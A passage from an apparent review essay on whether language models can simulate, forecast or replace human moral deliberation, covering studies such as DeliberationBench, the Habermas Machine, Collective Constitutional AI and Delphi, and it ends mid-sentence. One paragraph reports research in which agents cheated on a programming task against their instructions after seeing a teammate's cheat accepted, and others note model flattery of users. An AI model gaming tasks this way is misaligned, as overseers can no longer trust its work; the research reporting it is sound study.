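### Real people talking to a model

The evidence is more favourable when the people are real and only their discussion partner is a model. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans gave their views on policy proposals before and after chatting with one of six models. The 65 proposals came from earlier deliberative polls, so the researchers could compare the changes in views with those seen when people discussed the same proposals with one another. About a quarter of the participants talked to the model about travel instead of the proposals.

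The chats lasted about ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who discussed the proposals said that the conversation had changed their views. Opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, both on the political proposals and on the 34 of the 65 proposals that were about how chatbots should behave. People who had talked about travel showed no sign of this pattern, so the content of the conversation mattered. The six models had very similar effects.

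However, the conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. In the deliberative polls, the gap between the parties' average opinions shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the chats, the gap was 0.03 points wider, which is indistinguishable from no change. Individual opinions also became slightly more spread out, although the increase was not significantly larger than among people who talked about travel.

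Average opinion can move in the right direction without the gap shrinking. In an invented example, Democrats start at 7 and Republicans at 3:

| | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 7.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| After discussion with people | 6.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| After chatting with a model | 6.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

A benchmark that recorded only the average would give the last two rows the same score.

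Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell people what they want to hear more than a political opponent would, but they did not test this. The format could also explain the difference. People at a deliberative poll spend much longer on the subject and have to answer someone who disagrees with them. Unlike someone chatting alone with a model, they also learn what the other participants think.

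Still, the study shows that models can supply arguments and information that move people in roughly the same direction as organized discussion. This supports the idea that text preserves much of what people would say to one another. But the participants judged those arguments themselves, so the study doesn't show that a model could have predicted their response, let alone reproduced it by role-playing them.

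### Playing the participants and forecasting the result

In nearly all the simulations described here, a model acts as one or more of the participants. A researcher could instead describe the group to the model and ask it what will probably happen. A model could do badly at one of these tests and well at the other.

When agents play the participants, one agent's error can spread through the conversation. If the first speaker makes an argument that no real person would have made, the second replies to it. DEBATE found signs of such spreading, as models predicted opinions better when they could read what the real people had said than when they had to generate the whole conversation.

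A forecaster can predict a group's judgement without accurately reproducing its conversation. It could use what researchers have written about groups, such as the influence of the member with the middle view, and state how uncertain it is. For the five friends, a good forecast might be that they would probably settle near their middle rating of 3, with some chance of a much higher number if one of the stern pair knew something the others didn't. A simulation would have to invent the sender's request for secrecy to reach 7. Simulation has an advantage if it brings up arguments the forecaster would have missed, and Jang and colleagues see more promise in using simulation to collect arguments than to predict opinion.

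There is some reason to think forecasting would work better. Dillion and colleagues usually estimated how divided people were more accurately by asking a model directly than by sampling its answers, but the judgements they studied were made separately, without discussion.

The closest study of group results still relies on simulating the participants. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, recreated three foreign-policy experiments in which people decided alone, in groups of equals, or as a leader with advisers. One experiment tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved. The human data included 771 groups. Agents based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, discussed the same scenarios, and the researchers checked whether each change in the scenario had the same effect on the agents'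 decisions as on people's.

In five of six group comparisons, the simulated effect went in the same direction as the human one. But in the human experiments, discussion had not significantly reduced the biases people showed when deciding alone. A simulation could therefore get most of the group results right by repeating the individual ones, without capturing anything about discussion. The agents were worse at reproducing the disagreement that remained after discussion, and on two of the three tasks their final answers were more alike than people's.

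The agents also did not help predict who would respond most strongly. Zhu and colleagues checked 108 ways in which an effect might depend on a respondent's characteristics. People and agents agreed in 91 of them, and in all 91 neither showed a significant difference. The agents did not correctly identify any of the six differences that were significant among people, and they showed eleven significant differences that people did not.

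Researchers do not appear to have tested whether models can directly forecast how a discussion changes moral judgements. Such a test would need groups whose results were not yet public, because a model can easily give the right answer from memory, as the Shin-Kori poll shows. Researchers could recruit new groups of three like those in Buenos Aires, give a model each member's first rating and confidence, and ask how likely the group was to agree and on what number. They could then test whether the model adds anything by comparing its forecasts with the simple rule that a group settles on its middle member's rating.

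## Teaching models through simulated or real discussion

Developers can also train a model on the results of many conversations, hoping that it will then answer new questions as if it had talked them over. Conversations between language models or between people may improve a model's answers, but only people can supply something about human judgement that no model has learned yet. Five agents discussing the private message could have suggested that the sender might have asked for secrecy, but they could not have known whether this was true or how much it would matter to the five friends.

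### A hundred agents on a grid

Liu and colleagues, who want models to learn values through interaction as people do, built a simulated society called Sandbox. It has 100 agents on a 10-by-10 grid, all run by the same language model. The researchers set up three such societies, one with GPT-4 and two with older OpenAI models. They drew on a pool of 9,662 controversial or risky questions, such as how to steal money from a cash register without getting caught. Each exchange has four steps:

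1. An agent receives a question, looks up what it said about the most similar earlier question, and drafts an answer that fits.
2. Some of the agents around it rate the draft from 1 to 7 and explain their ratings.
3. The agent revises its draft in the light of these comments and stores the new version in its memory.
4. Observers without a memory, run by ChatGPT, rate the draft and the revision for how well they fit social values and how engaging they are.

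The simulation stops when the product of the observers' two ratings no longer improves. Liu and colleagues write that each stored answer "reflects a group consensus rather than an individual opinion". This uses "consensus" loosely, because the neighbours never accept the revised answer or learn what the others think of it. The stored answer is one agent's opinion, revised after criticism.

The researchers turned the exchanges into training samples, 169,000 by the paper's main count, although its appendix gives 42,000 and 93,800 for two released versions. They used the samples to train Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, in three stages:

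- In imitation, the model learns to prefer highly rated answers to poorly rated answers to the same question.
- In self-critic, it learns to write the comments that explain a rating.
- In realignment, it receives a question with a bad answer attached, and learns to write both the criticism and a better answer.

The first and third stages use a special training penalty. Let J stand for the ordinary loss on an answer, which is low when the model finds the answer probable, and r for the answer's rating. For several answers to one question, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

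J(best) + λ × Σ max{J(best) − J(i) + M × (r(best) − r(i)), 0}

The sum runs over all answers except the best-rated one. M is a constant, and λ, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.2, sets the weight of the second part. The first part trains the model to produce the best answer. The second part penalizes the model for assigning too much probability to worse answers, and requires a wider gap between the best answer and those rated much lower.

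Suppose that M is 0.1, the best answer has a rating of 7 and a loss of 2.0, and another answer has a loss of 2.1. If the other answer's rating is 6, the required gap between the losses is 0.1, which already exists, so there is no penalty. If the rating is 3, the required gap is 0.4. The shortfall of 0.3 adds 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 to the total, and training makes the bad answer even less likely. The formula takes the ratings as given, so if the neighbours rated cruel answers 7 and kind ones 3, training would favour the cruel answers just as strongly.

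### What the results show

The first two columns of the table show people's ratings of the answers on a scale from 1 to 10. The other two show how often a model picked the morally better option in two existing collections of test cases, Moral Stories and ETHICS.

| | Ordinary questions | Questions with a bad answer attached | Moral Stories | ETHICS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca before this training | 5.49 | 2.52 | 40% | 39% |
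| RRHF, a rival training method | 6.40 | 6.24 | 74% | 63% |
| Imitation only | 6.43 | 6.27 | 70% | 62% |
| Imitation and self-critic | 6.56 | 6.59 | 72% | 64% |
| All three stages | 7.35 | 8.23 | 78% | 65% |
| ChatGPT, for reference | 7.72 | 8.43 | 84% | 76% |

The largest gain from the third stage, from 6.59 to 8.23, is on questions with a harmful answer added to the end. The researchers added these answers to trick the model into continuing in the same vein. The realignment stage trains the model on prompts of much the same form, so some of the gain probably comes from practice with the format. On ETHICS, the second and third stages together added only three percentage points.

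RRHF and the other rival training methods used the same simulated conversations, so the comparison shows that Liu and colleagues' method makes better use of the data, but not that conversation was a better source of data than something simpler. Liu and colleagues also report that training on multi-agent data improved answers faster than training on data from agents without memories. A stricter test would train a second model on drafts that each agent revised without comments from others, as in Jang and colleagues' sealed monologues.

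### Where the ratings come from

Language models gave all the ratings that the small model learned from. The researchers instructed them to rate how well an answer fit "shared social values", for example by being harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful. The agents thus applied the researchers' standard, using whatever they had already learned about what those words mean. People rated the finished model's answers, but the researchers did not use those ratings to train it.

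Information theory gives this limitation an exact form. Let H be what a community currently thinks about some question, T all the human writing, ratings and instructions that shaped the agents, and S the transcript of their discussion. Apart from random choices during the simulation, S depends on H only through T. It follows that

I(H; S) ≤ I(H; T),

where I measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. However long the agents talk, their transcript cannot reveal more about the community than T already did. If opinion has moved since T was collected, the agents have no way to discover this from one another.

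The small model could still gain from the exercise, because T includes human ratings that it had never seen. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and ChatGPT on people's judgements of answers, and the small model learned some of these judgements from the conversations. The simulations suggest that the earlier ratings mattered. Societies of models that had already been through alignment training reached better answers in fewer rounds, whereas replacing a 6.8-billion-parameter model with a 175-billion-parameter one made little difference to how well a society did.

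A model that learns moral judgements from other models also inherits those models' gaps. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that simulations with publicly available models may mostly reflect mainstream values, and suggest that representing some groups would require models trained on text from those communities.

### Rehearsing the consequences

The best reply to this objection is that a model may know more than its answers show. Students can learn a lot from exercises that contain nothing beyond what was in the textbook. Pang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation*, make this argument for their method, MATRIX. They write that it works by "activating the knowledge about societal norms already inherent in LLMs", which pre-training leaves scattered and underused.

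In MATRIX, a single model plays every part. It first drafts an answer to a user's request, then invents the people and objects that the answer would affect and acts out what happens when the user follows the advice. If a user asks how to steal from a cash register, for example, the model might play the thief, the cashier who gets the blame and the shop's owner. The same model also rejects implausible actions and decides which characters learn of each event. Finally, it summarizes the consequences, criticizes its draft and rewrites it. To save time, Pang and colleagues trained the model on its revised answers so that it could give them without acting out the scene.

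They started with models that had not been through alignment training, so a stronger model was not passing on its values during the simulation. GPT-4 judged the MATRIX-trained model with 30 billion parameters better than its original version in 80% to 84% of comparisons, depending on the test set. Against a model trained with Liu and colleagues' method, the MATRIX-trained model won 73% to 80% of comparisons and lost 4% to 13%. In 875 human ratings, a smaller MATRIX-trained model did better than GPT-4. Simulations with more characters and more interactions led to more harmless answers.

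This is good evidence that models do not automatically use everything they have learned about harm. But the tests mainly measured whether a model avoids harmful answers, and almost everyone agrees that it should not help a thief. On questions that divide people, the training text contains conflicting views, and getting a model to use more of what it has learned does not determine which view it should express. A rehearsal could bring up the stake that a landlord, a couple and their neighbours each have in whether unmarried people live together, but it could not reveal how the neighbours feel about it this year.

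### A model that argues with itself

If better use of existing knowledge is enough, rewarding good arguments should also improve moral judgements. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested this with a small version of Google's Gemma 4. They took 156 dilemmas from four 19th-century novels and used a logic program to check that each contained two duties that a person could fulfil separately but not together. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight competing arguments from an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. It then compared every pair in both orders, making 56 comparisons, and training rewarded the winning arguments.

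The model was a reasonable judge of arguments at the start. On 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people, it gave a clear preference in about two thirds of cases, and in 78.5% of those it chose the argument that people had rated higher. The researchers then tested its moral judgement on new material:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
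| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Identifies the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, the model was more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but its judgments were no better. If two flatmates each described the same quarrel, it was about as likely as before to tell both that they were in the right. It also used "must" and "should" much more often. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the easiest premise available, the one the user supplied.

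They point out that no rule-based check exists for moral reasoning. A model can improve at mathematics by training on its own attempts because a proof checker can identify the valid proofs. Here, the only check on the arguments was the model's own preference, which became less stable with training. The model reversed its choice on 38.5% of the human-written pairs when their order changed, up from 29.9% before training.

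The experiment trained one small model, once for each version of the method, and people did not rate the model's new arguments. Other designs, such as one with a separate judge, may do better. But the result shows why a more consistent model is not necessarily closer to what people think. For example, a model that always answered "wrong" would never change its verdict when the options swapped places, even if people disagreed with it.

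### Norms that models form among themselves

Models that interact can also develop shared habits that come from neither their instructions nor any human group. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had agents play a version of the naming game that Centola and Baronchelli had run with people. In groups of 24, agents were paired at random and each picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if the two matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent could see only its last five rounds. With each of the four models tested, the group settled on a single letter, in three cases within about 15 rounds.

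No name had an advantage in the human game, but among the agents some letters won much more often than others, and the favored letters varied by model. A letter sometimes won even when individual agents had no initial preference for it. In a game with only Q and M, agents based on Meta's Llama 3.1 initially chose each about half the time, but their groups tended to settle on M.

The bias came from how the agents reacted to failure. An agent that played M when its partner played Q, then played Q when its partner played M, chose M next 85% of the time. With M and Q swapped, the agent chose Q next only 45% of the time. By the third round, agents chose M about 56% of the time overall. This made M more likely to succeed, so its lead grew.

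Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the other letter, like the confederates in the human experiments. The share needed to overturn the convention was about a quarter among people. Among the agents, it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started with the weaker letter abandoned it even without these added agents.

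These results are weak evidence of how current models would settle a moral question, because letters have no moral content and the models are now old. But a developer who trained a new model on the agreements of such a society would teach it the old model's quirks. Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed the problem, since they started out with no preference.

Bad norms can spread too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that 94% of agents based on one OpenAI model cheated on a programming task after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, although their instructions forbade it and their stored knowledge had not changed. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, however, never copied a teammate's accepted cheat.

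### Drafting statements for people to criticize

Other projects involve real people. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), a model acts as a mediator and collects each group member's views privately. The researchers call it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. In their experiments, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five, considered public policy questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

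Each participant spends five minutes writing an opinion, usually with reasons. One language model drafts many group statements from these opinions, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. The system uses the predicted rankings to run a simulated election and shows participants the top drafts. They rank these drafts themselves, write criticisms of the winner, and then vote on a new set of drafts that takes the criticisms into account. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

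To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and had one member of each write the group's statement. These mediators were amateurs, though they received some training and could earn a bonus. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still agreed with them more than with the human ones after the researchers accounted for length.

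Participants' views also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages on each side of a question, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, which is equivalent to one person in a group of five joining the majority in one of every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

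In a control experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and agreement did not change, so learning what others think was not enough to increase it. But groups seem to have converged in a similar way when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the effect may come from any good mediator.

The statements also reflected minority opinions. Minorities made up 29% of participants on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29%. After the criticisms, that weight rose to 36%. Still, people moved towards the majority's position more often than towards the minority's.

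Here, new human judgement does enter the model. If one of the five friends had typed that the sender had asked for secrecy, the statement could have included this, and the others could have reconsidered. The researchers had also used opinions, criticisms and ratings from earlier groups to train the model that writes the drafts and the one that predicts the rankings. But one group's conclusions do not change how the system answers the next group unless developers retrain it. When the researchers ran a virtual citizens' assembly in spring 2023 with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%. The model would not reflect any later change in those people's views.

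The process also leaves people out, because it covers only UK residents and requires them to put their opinions in writing. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later essay about the system, warns that the predicted rankings may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. It compares this to giving some voters a confusing ballot. Participants correct some errors when they vote on the drafts, but they can only choose among drafts that the simulated election has already selected. The system also doesn't check facts, so a group's false beliefs can end up in its statement.

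Participants never speak to one another, either. Private mediation protects them from pressure to conform, but it keeps them from seeing how a remark affects someone. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation.

### Letting the public write the principles

The Habermas Machine helps a group agree on a statement. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) instead wanted the public to shape how a model behaves with everyone. They started from Constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses it to judge and improve its own answers during training. Huang, Liao and colleagues asked Americans to write the constitution.

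They recruited 1,002 adults who were representative of the country in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's short statements, and had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

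Picking the statements with the most votes would have favoured the larger of two camps. Huang and colleagues therefore sorted participants into groups with similar voting patterns, which produced two groups, and multiplied the shares of each group that agreed with a statement:

score = (share agreeing in group A) × (share agreeing in group B)

In an invented example, group A has 700 members and group B has 400. The first statement has support from 95% of A and 60% of B, and the second has support from 80% of each. The first has more supporters overall (82% compared with 80%), but it scores only 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, while the second scores 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. The method therefore ranks the second statement higher, because both groups can accept it.

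The highest-scoring statements were added to the constitution until it contained 95 separate ideas, as many as Anthropic's existing one. This put the cut-off at about 0.72, the score a statement gets if 85% of each group agrees with it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring softens this, but it protects only minorities large and distinct enough to form a group. If a tenth of the population rejects a principle and is spread evenly across both groups, the principle can still score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is high enough to be included.

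Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias in nine social categories and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the topic positively, while the other model was more likely to refuse to answer.

This is new information about what people want from a chatbot, which is not the same as what they consider right and wrong. The votes are also closer to separate judgements than to discussed ones, because participants could read one another's statements but could not reply or ask for reasons. The researchers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because such people had given unusable answers in a pilot. That is understandable, but the technology affects them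 too.

### Asking which value is wiser

Agreement on a statement means little if people interpret it differently. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) complain that the public constitution process produced statements such as "The AI should always do the right thing". People on both sides of almost any moral dispute could vote for that statement.

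Their alternative asks people about particular situations. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks a chatbot what to do. A language model interviews each participant about what matters in giving such advice and writes the answer on a "values card". One card might be about helping the girl make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and another about helping her find people with more life experience. Participants then see pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that situation. The results form a "moral graph", in which arrows point from each value to the ones people consider wiser.

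Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive questions. About 89% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if it did not rank their own value as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience often ranked at the top. On the abortion question, these included values from women who had sought advice about abortion themselves, although nobody had designated them as experts.

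Comparing values this way resembles responding to a reason more than voting on a slogan does. But part of the agreement may come from what the cards leave out. Klingefjord and colleagues define values as things a person pays attention to when making a choice, and exclude ideological commitments such as being "pro-life". Someone who thinks that abortion is simply wrong, and that good advice would say so, cannot put this verdict on a card. So the participants may have agreed on how to talk to the girl while still disagreeing just as much about abortion. The interviewer, a language model, may also have influenced how people worded their values.

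Klingefjord and colleagues left the last step, training a model on the graph, to future work, so we don't know whether the participants would recognize their values in such a model's answers. The graph also covers only three questions and reflects how 500 Americans saw them at one time.

### How the model reads the principles

Even when people choose the principles, a model interprets them in practice. In Constitutional AI, a model compares possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and these choices are then used to train the final model. The people who chose the principles aren't consulted on each case. If the principle is to do the right thing, the model has to work out what is right from what it learned in pre-training and post-training, so the old text still influences how the principle is applied.

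More specific principles leave less room for this. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, cites earlier work in which a few general principles were enough to make a model fairly harmless, while specific ones gave finer control over its behaviour. But specific principles are harder to agree on. Most people would vote for honesty, but fewer would agree on whether a chatbot should tell a dying man that his daughter never forgave him.

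*C3AI* also points out that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained in this way follows any particular principle. Huang and colleagues did not measure this directly, so they could show that the two constitutions produced different models, but not that the public's model followed the public's constitution.

Researchers could check this directly by showing participants the model's answers to new questions, without saying which constitution it had learned from, and asking which answers fit the principles they had voted for. They could also have a second group discuss the principles before voting, as participants in deliberative polls have done with proposals about how chatbots should behave. If the two groups chose different principles, a model trained on the first group's votes would not reflect the effect of discussion. Repeating the vote every year or two would show how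 quickly the answers go out of date.

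## Whether a predicted consensus can stand in for a reached one

If developers built a model that could perfectly predict what any group would agree on, a group might be tempted to adopt its prediction instead of working out an agreement themselves.

In a hypothetical case, a charity wants to open a shelter for 40 homeless people in a disused school. In a survey, 38% of the town's residents support the plan and 62% oppose it. The council has scheduled a public meeting, followed by a vote. A model predicts that the discussion will change enough minds for the shelter to win with 54% of the vote, and this prediction is correct. Winter is coming and the meeting would take weeks to organize, so the council considers cancelling it and issuing the permit at once.

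The most obvious loss would be the change of mind itself. The model predicted what people would think after a meeting. Without one, 62% of residents still oppose the shelter, and the first neighbour who complains about it will find that most others agree. The town also has no consensus, because its residents can't know that they share an agreement they never reached. (Even a 54% vote would not be a consensus about the shelter, though nearly everyone might agree to accept the result of a fair vote.)

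The council could publish the arguments that the model predicts will persuade people. Some residents might then change their minds at home, as people did in the chats that Hewitt and colleagues studied. It is a philosophical question whether the result would still lack anything that a reached consensus has.

### The argument from debate

Talat and colleagues directed their objection at Delphi, the 2021 model that learned from crowd workers to give moral verdicts. Talat and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

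1. A society's moral views form and change through debate and through dissent from what people used to accept.
2. A model trained on recorded judgements can at best reproduce what one population thought at one time.
3. Averaging those judgements is not a debate and cannot replace one.
4. A moral verdict tells people how things ought to be, so a system that issues verdicts creates and reinforces norms.
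5. People cannot argue with such a system or hold it responsible.

They conclude that automating moral decisions closes off the debate that ethics depends on, and that models like Delphi are therefore "unsafe at any accuracy".

The claim that moral views change through dissent has good historical support. Talat and colleagues point to the abolition of slavery and the growing acceptance of gay people. But norms can also change without debate, as when the men in Riyadh acted differently after seeing a single figure. Even if people usually reach their moral views through debate, a view reached another way could still be right.

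The claims about recorded judgements and averages apply to Delphi but not to the model in the shelter case, which correctly predicts what people will think after a debate. Only the argument's claims about verdicts and responsibility could count against a perfect forecast.

Talat and colleagues observe that crowd workers can answer for their own judgements, but that Delphi recombines these into new verdicts that no individual holds. In the town, the council can still answer for the decision, because residents can vote it out. The danger is that the council will say the model decided. Some legal systems, including the European Union's, let people challenge automated decisions that affect their rights. But the forecast is accurate, and a resident who challenged it could dispute only its accuracy, not whether the shelter is a good idea.

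Whether a forecast closes a debate depends on how people use it. If the council published the forecast a month before the meeting, it might draw more people and give them something to argue about. Delphi provoked much public argument, including the critique by Talat and colleagues. So their case against replacing a debate with a model's output is stronger than their case against producing the output at all.

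### The Delphi researchers' reply

In a revised version of their 2021 paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi describes moral opinion and does not prescribe it. The World Values Survey has reported moral opinions from many countries since 1981, and its researchers would probably deny endorsing those opinions. Jiang and colleagues want people to read Delphi's answers the same way, and do not endorse using Delphi to make decisions.

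The distinction is sound, but Delphi's answers did not express it, since Delphi answered "it's wrong" rather than "most American crowd workers would call this wrong". According to the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the institute that released Delphi first billed it as a "moral machine". The institute added a disclaimer within days and soon afterwards required visitors to accept a set of terms before asking anything. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the risk that people will treat such a system as a moral authority.

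Even a carefully labelled description can affect norms, though not always by reinforcing them. The figure that the men in Riyadh saw weakened one.

The two groups also disagree about conflicting judgements. Talat and colleagues argue that a diverse set of judgements is useful for describing a population, but that a system of ethics built from it would contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues call this argument a philosophical mistake. Moral philosophers usually start from conflicting intuitions, then use a method called reflective equilibrium, adjusting both their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two are consistent. This is a fair answer to the general point, but Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi doesn't resolve conflicts this way, so it only defends a possible future system that does.

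Both papers discuss the wisdom of crowds. Talat and colleagues recall a contest in which the average guess of an ox's weight was very close, but write that morality, unlike the ox's weight, has no single answer that anybody can check. Jiang and colleagues take no side on whether moral truths exist, but suggest that someone who believes in them could see averaging judgements as similar to averaging guesses about the number of marbles in a jar.

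Averaging cannot remove an error that most people share. Talat and colleagues note that in parts of Europe a majority holds prejudiced views about Roma people. Asking more people there would measure the prejudice more precisely, but it would not bring anyone closer to a moral truth.

The 2025 journal version puts more weight on the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951, Rawls proposed looking for patterns in many people's judgements about many cases. He later argued that ethics must "work from both ends", with principles of justice and common opinion correcting each other. Jiang and colleagues say Delphi supplies only the part that starts from people's judgements. They prefer to start there because it leaves less room for the researchers' own values, but they accept that it brings in the prejudices of the people they ask.

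They therefore tested combining Delphi with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as a rule against killing. The original Delphi had called genocide "okay" if it created jobs. Adding the rules raised accuracy by 3.7% on morally extreme questions that users had tried on Delphi, but lowered it by 2.0% on the ordinary test of agreement with crowd workers. Anyone who prefers the combined system accepts slightly worse predictions of what people say in exchange for better answers on questions where a mistake would be appalling.

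Jiang and colleagues write that Delphi "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" to everyday moral decisions. They leave theorists and society to debate whether a better successor should ever advise people, so they agree with their critics at least about who should settle that question.

Other researchers still mix description and prescription. In *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues surveyed 45 datasets for testing models' moral judgement. They could not tell for three of these whether the data describe what people think or set a standard of what is right. They traced most of the 45 back to three earlier datasets, built mainly from Reddit posts and crowd workers' answers.

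### Why Habermas wanted everyone to take part

Jürgen Habermas, after whom the Habermas Machine is named, gave a reason why even a perfect moral thinker should not decide alone. His discourse ethics rests on a principle he called (D), which he states in *Communicative Ethics* (Habermas, 1998). Under (D), a norm can claim to be valid only if everyone it concerns could accept it as participants in a practical discourse. In such a discourse, people give reasons and nobody uses force. A second principle, (U), has the participants test a norm by asking whether all of them could freely accept the consequences for each person's interests and values if everyone observed it.

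Habermas reworked Immanuel Kant's idea that each person should consider whether everyone could follow the rule behind an action. He objected that a person doing this alone would have to imagine themselves into everyone else's situation. Kant assumed people could do that, but it is plausible only if they all live in similar conditions and want similar things. In a modern society, a homeowner who imagines being homeless may just imagine a homeowner who has lost their house. People have to test the rule from their own understanding of themselves, which they may revise when they hear how others see them.

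This argument is strong against a solitary philosopher but weaker against the model in the shelter case. It seems to rest on the claim that one person cannot know enough about the others. By assumption, the model has this information, including how people will revise their views as they talk. Principle (D) also requires only that everyone *could* accept the norm. If that is enough to make a norm valid, an accurate prediction of what people would accept could establish its validity without a discussion.

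But better knowledge cannot answer another of Habermas's claims. When people agree on a factual statement after a good discussion, their agreement is a sign that the statement is true. In ethics, he thought, agreement also helps make the norm valid, and it expresses the freedom of people who see themselves as making the rules they live under. He called each person's "yes" or "no" "nonsubstitutable".

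Someone may know for certain that their partner will say yes at the wedding, but the two are not married until the partner says it. If agreeing to a norm is an act of this kind, the council lacks the residents' agreement however accurate its forecast is.

Some moral norms may not work like this. A marriage needs both partners' consent because it creates new obligations between them, but a rule against torturing prisoners seems to bind a guard who has never agreed to it. The comparison with marriage fits the shelter better, because the residents are deciding how to use a building and share the inconvenience. Many arrangements would be acceptable there, and somebody has to choose one.

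Even the real vote would fall short of Habermas's standard, which requires the agreement of everyone concerned, including the people who would sleep in the shelter, and not just a majority of residents. He also distinguished a bargain, in which each side pursues its own interests, from an agreement based on reasons that convince everyone. Shopkeepers who drop their objections in return for free parking have made a bargain.

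Habermas believed that using language to reach understanding is more basic than using it to get one's way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* reports that most commentators think his arguments for this fail, although some consider the distinction useful. If people at real meetings mostly bargain, those meetings have less of the special value Habermas saw in discussion, and a council loses less by cancelling one.

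### What nobody could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism also ties morality to agreement, but it doesn't require anyone to meet. On his view, set out in 1998, an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles for living together that nobody could reasonably reject. To apply this test, one compares the objections that people in different positions could raise. A man who would otherwise sleep outside in January has a strong objection to a principle that lets towns refuse shelters whenever the neighbours dislike them. A homeowner who expects more noise has a weaker objection to a principle that requires towns to allow shelters.

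One careful person could in principle make this comparison alone, because it depends on the reasons people have, not on what they would say at a meeting. Scanlon looked at the reasons that anyone in a given position would typically have, so the person making the comparison does not need to know every resident in detail.

This makes the forecast much less important, because the model predicts what people will accept, while Scanlon asks what they would have good reason to refuse. If nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allows the shelter, allowing it would be permissible even if 90% of the town voted against it. But 54% support would not make it right if somebody could reasonably reject every such principle.

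Someone who accepts Scanlon's view could still want the council to hold the meeting. A person reasoning alone may overlook an objection, such as that the only route from the bus stop to the shelter has no pavement. Residents might also reasonably reject a principle that let officials skip a promised vote whenever they were sure of the result. That objection is about how the council treats people, so it would apply even if the council chose the right outcome.

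### Calculating the agreement

In a related proposal, *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) accept that AI systems will often have to work out what people would agree to without asking them. They start from the agreement people would reach with perfect information and unlimited time. Since nobody can calculate this in most real cases, they suggest that a system should choose between approximations that take less effort. It can follow an existing rule, simulate a negotiation, or bring people together to negotiate. The more unusual the situation and the higher the stakes, the more effort it should put in.

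Unlike Scanlon, they mainly define a good agreement by mutual benefit, although they mention his test as an alternative. Each person must end up better off than without the agreement. One way to find the best arrangement is to multiply everyone's gains together and choose the largest product. The following example, with invented numbers, compares two plans for the shelter with having no shelter:

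| Plan | Homeless people's gain | Nearest neighbours' gain | Rest of the town's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 beds, charity repairs the playground | 9 | 0.5 | 2 | 11.5 | 9 |
| 30 beds, same repairs and staff on duty all night | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 24 |

The first plan has the larger total gain, but the second has the larger product of gains because the neighbours gain more than a token amount. If the neighbours would lose under every plan, no agreement of this kind would exist, because everyone must enter it freely. A vote could still impose a loss on them.

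Levine and colleagues also give a formula for deciding how much effort to spend. The system should choose the method with the highest value of

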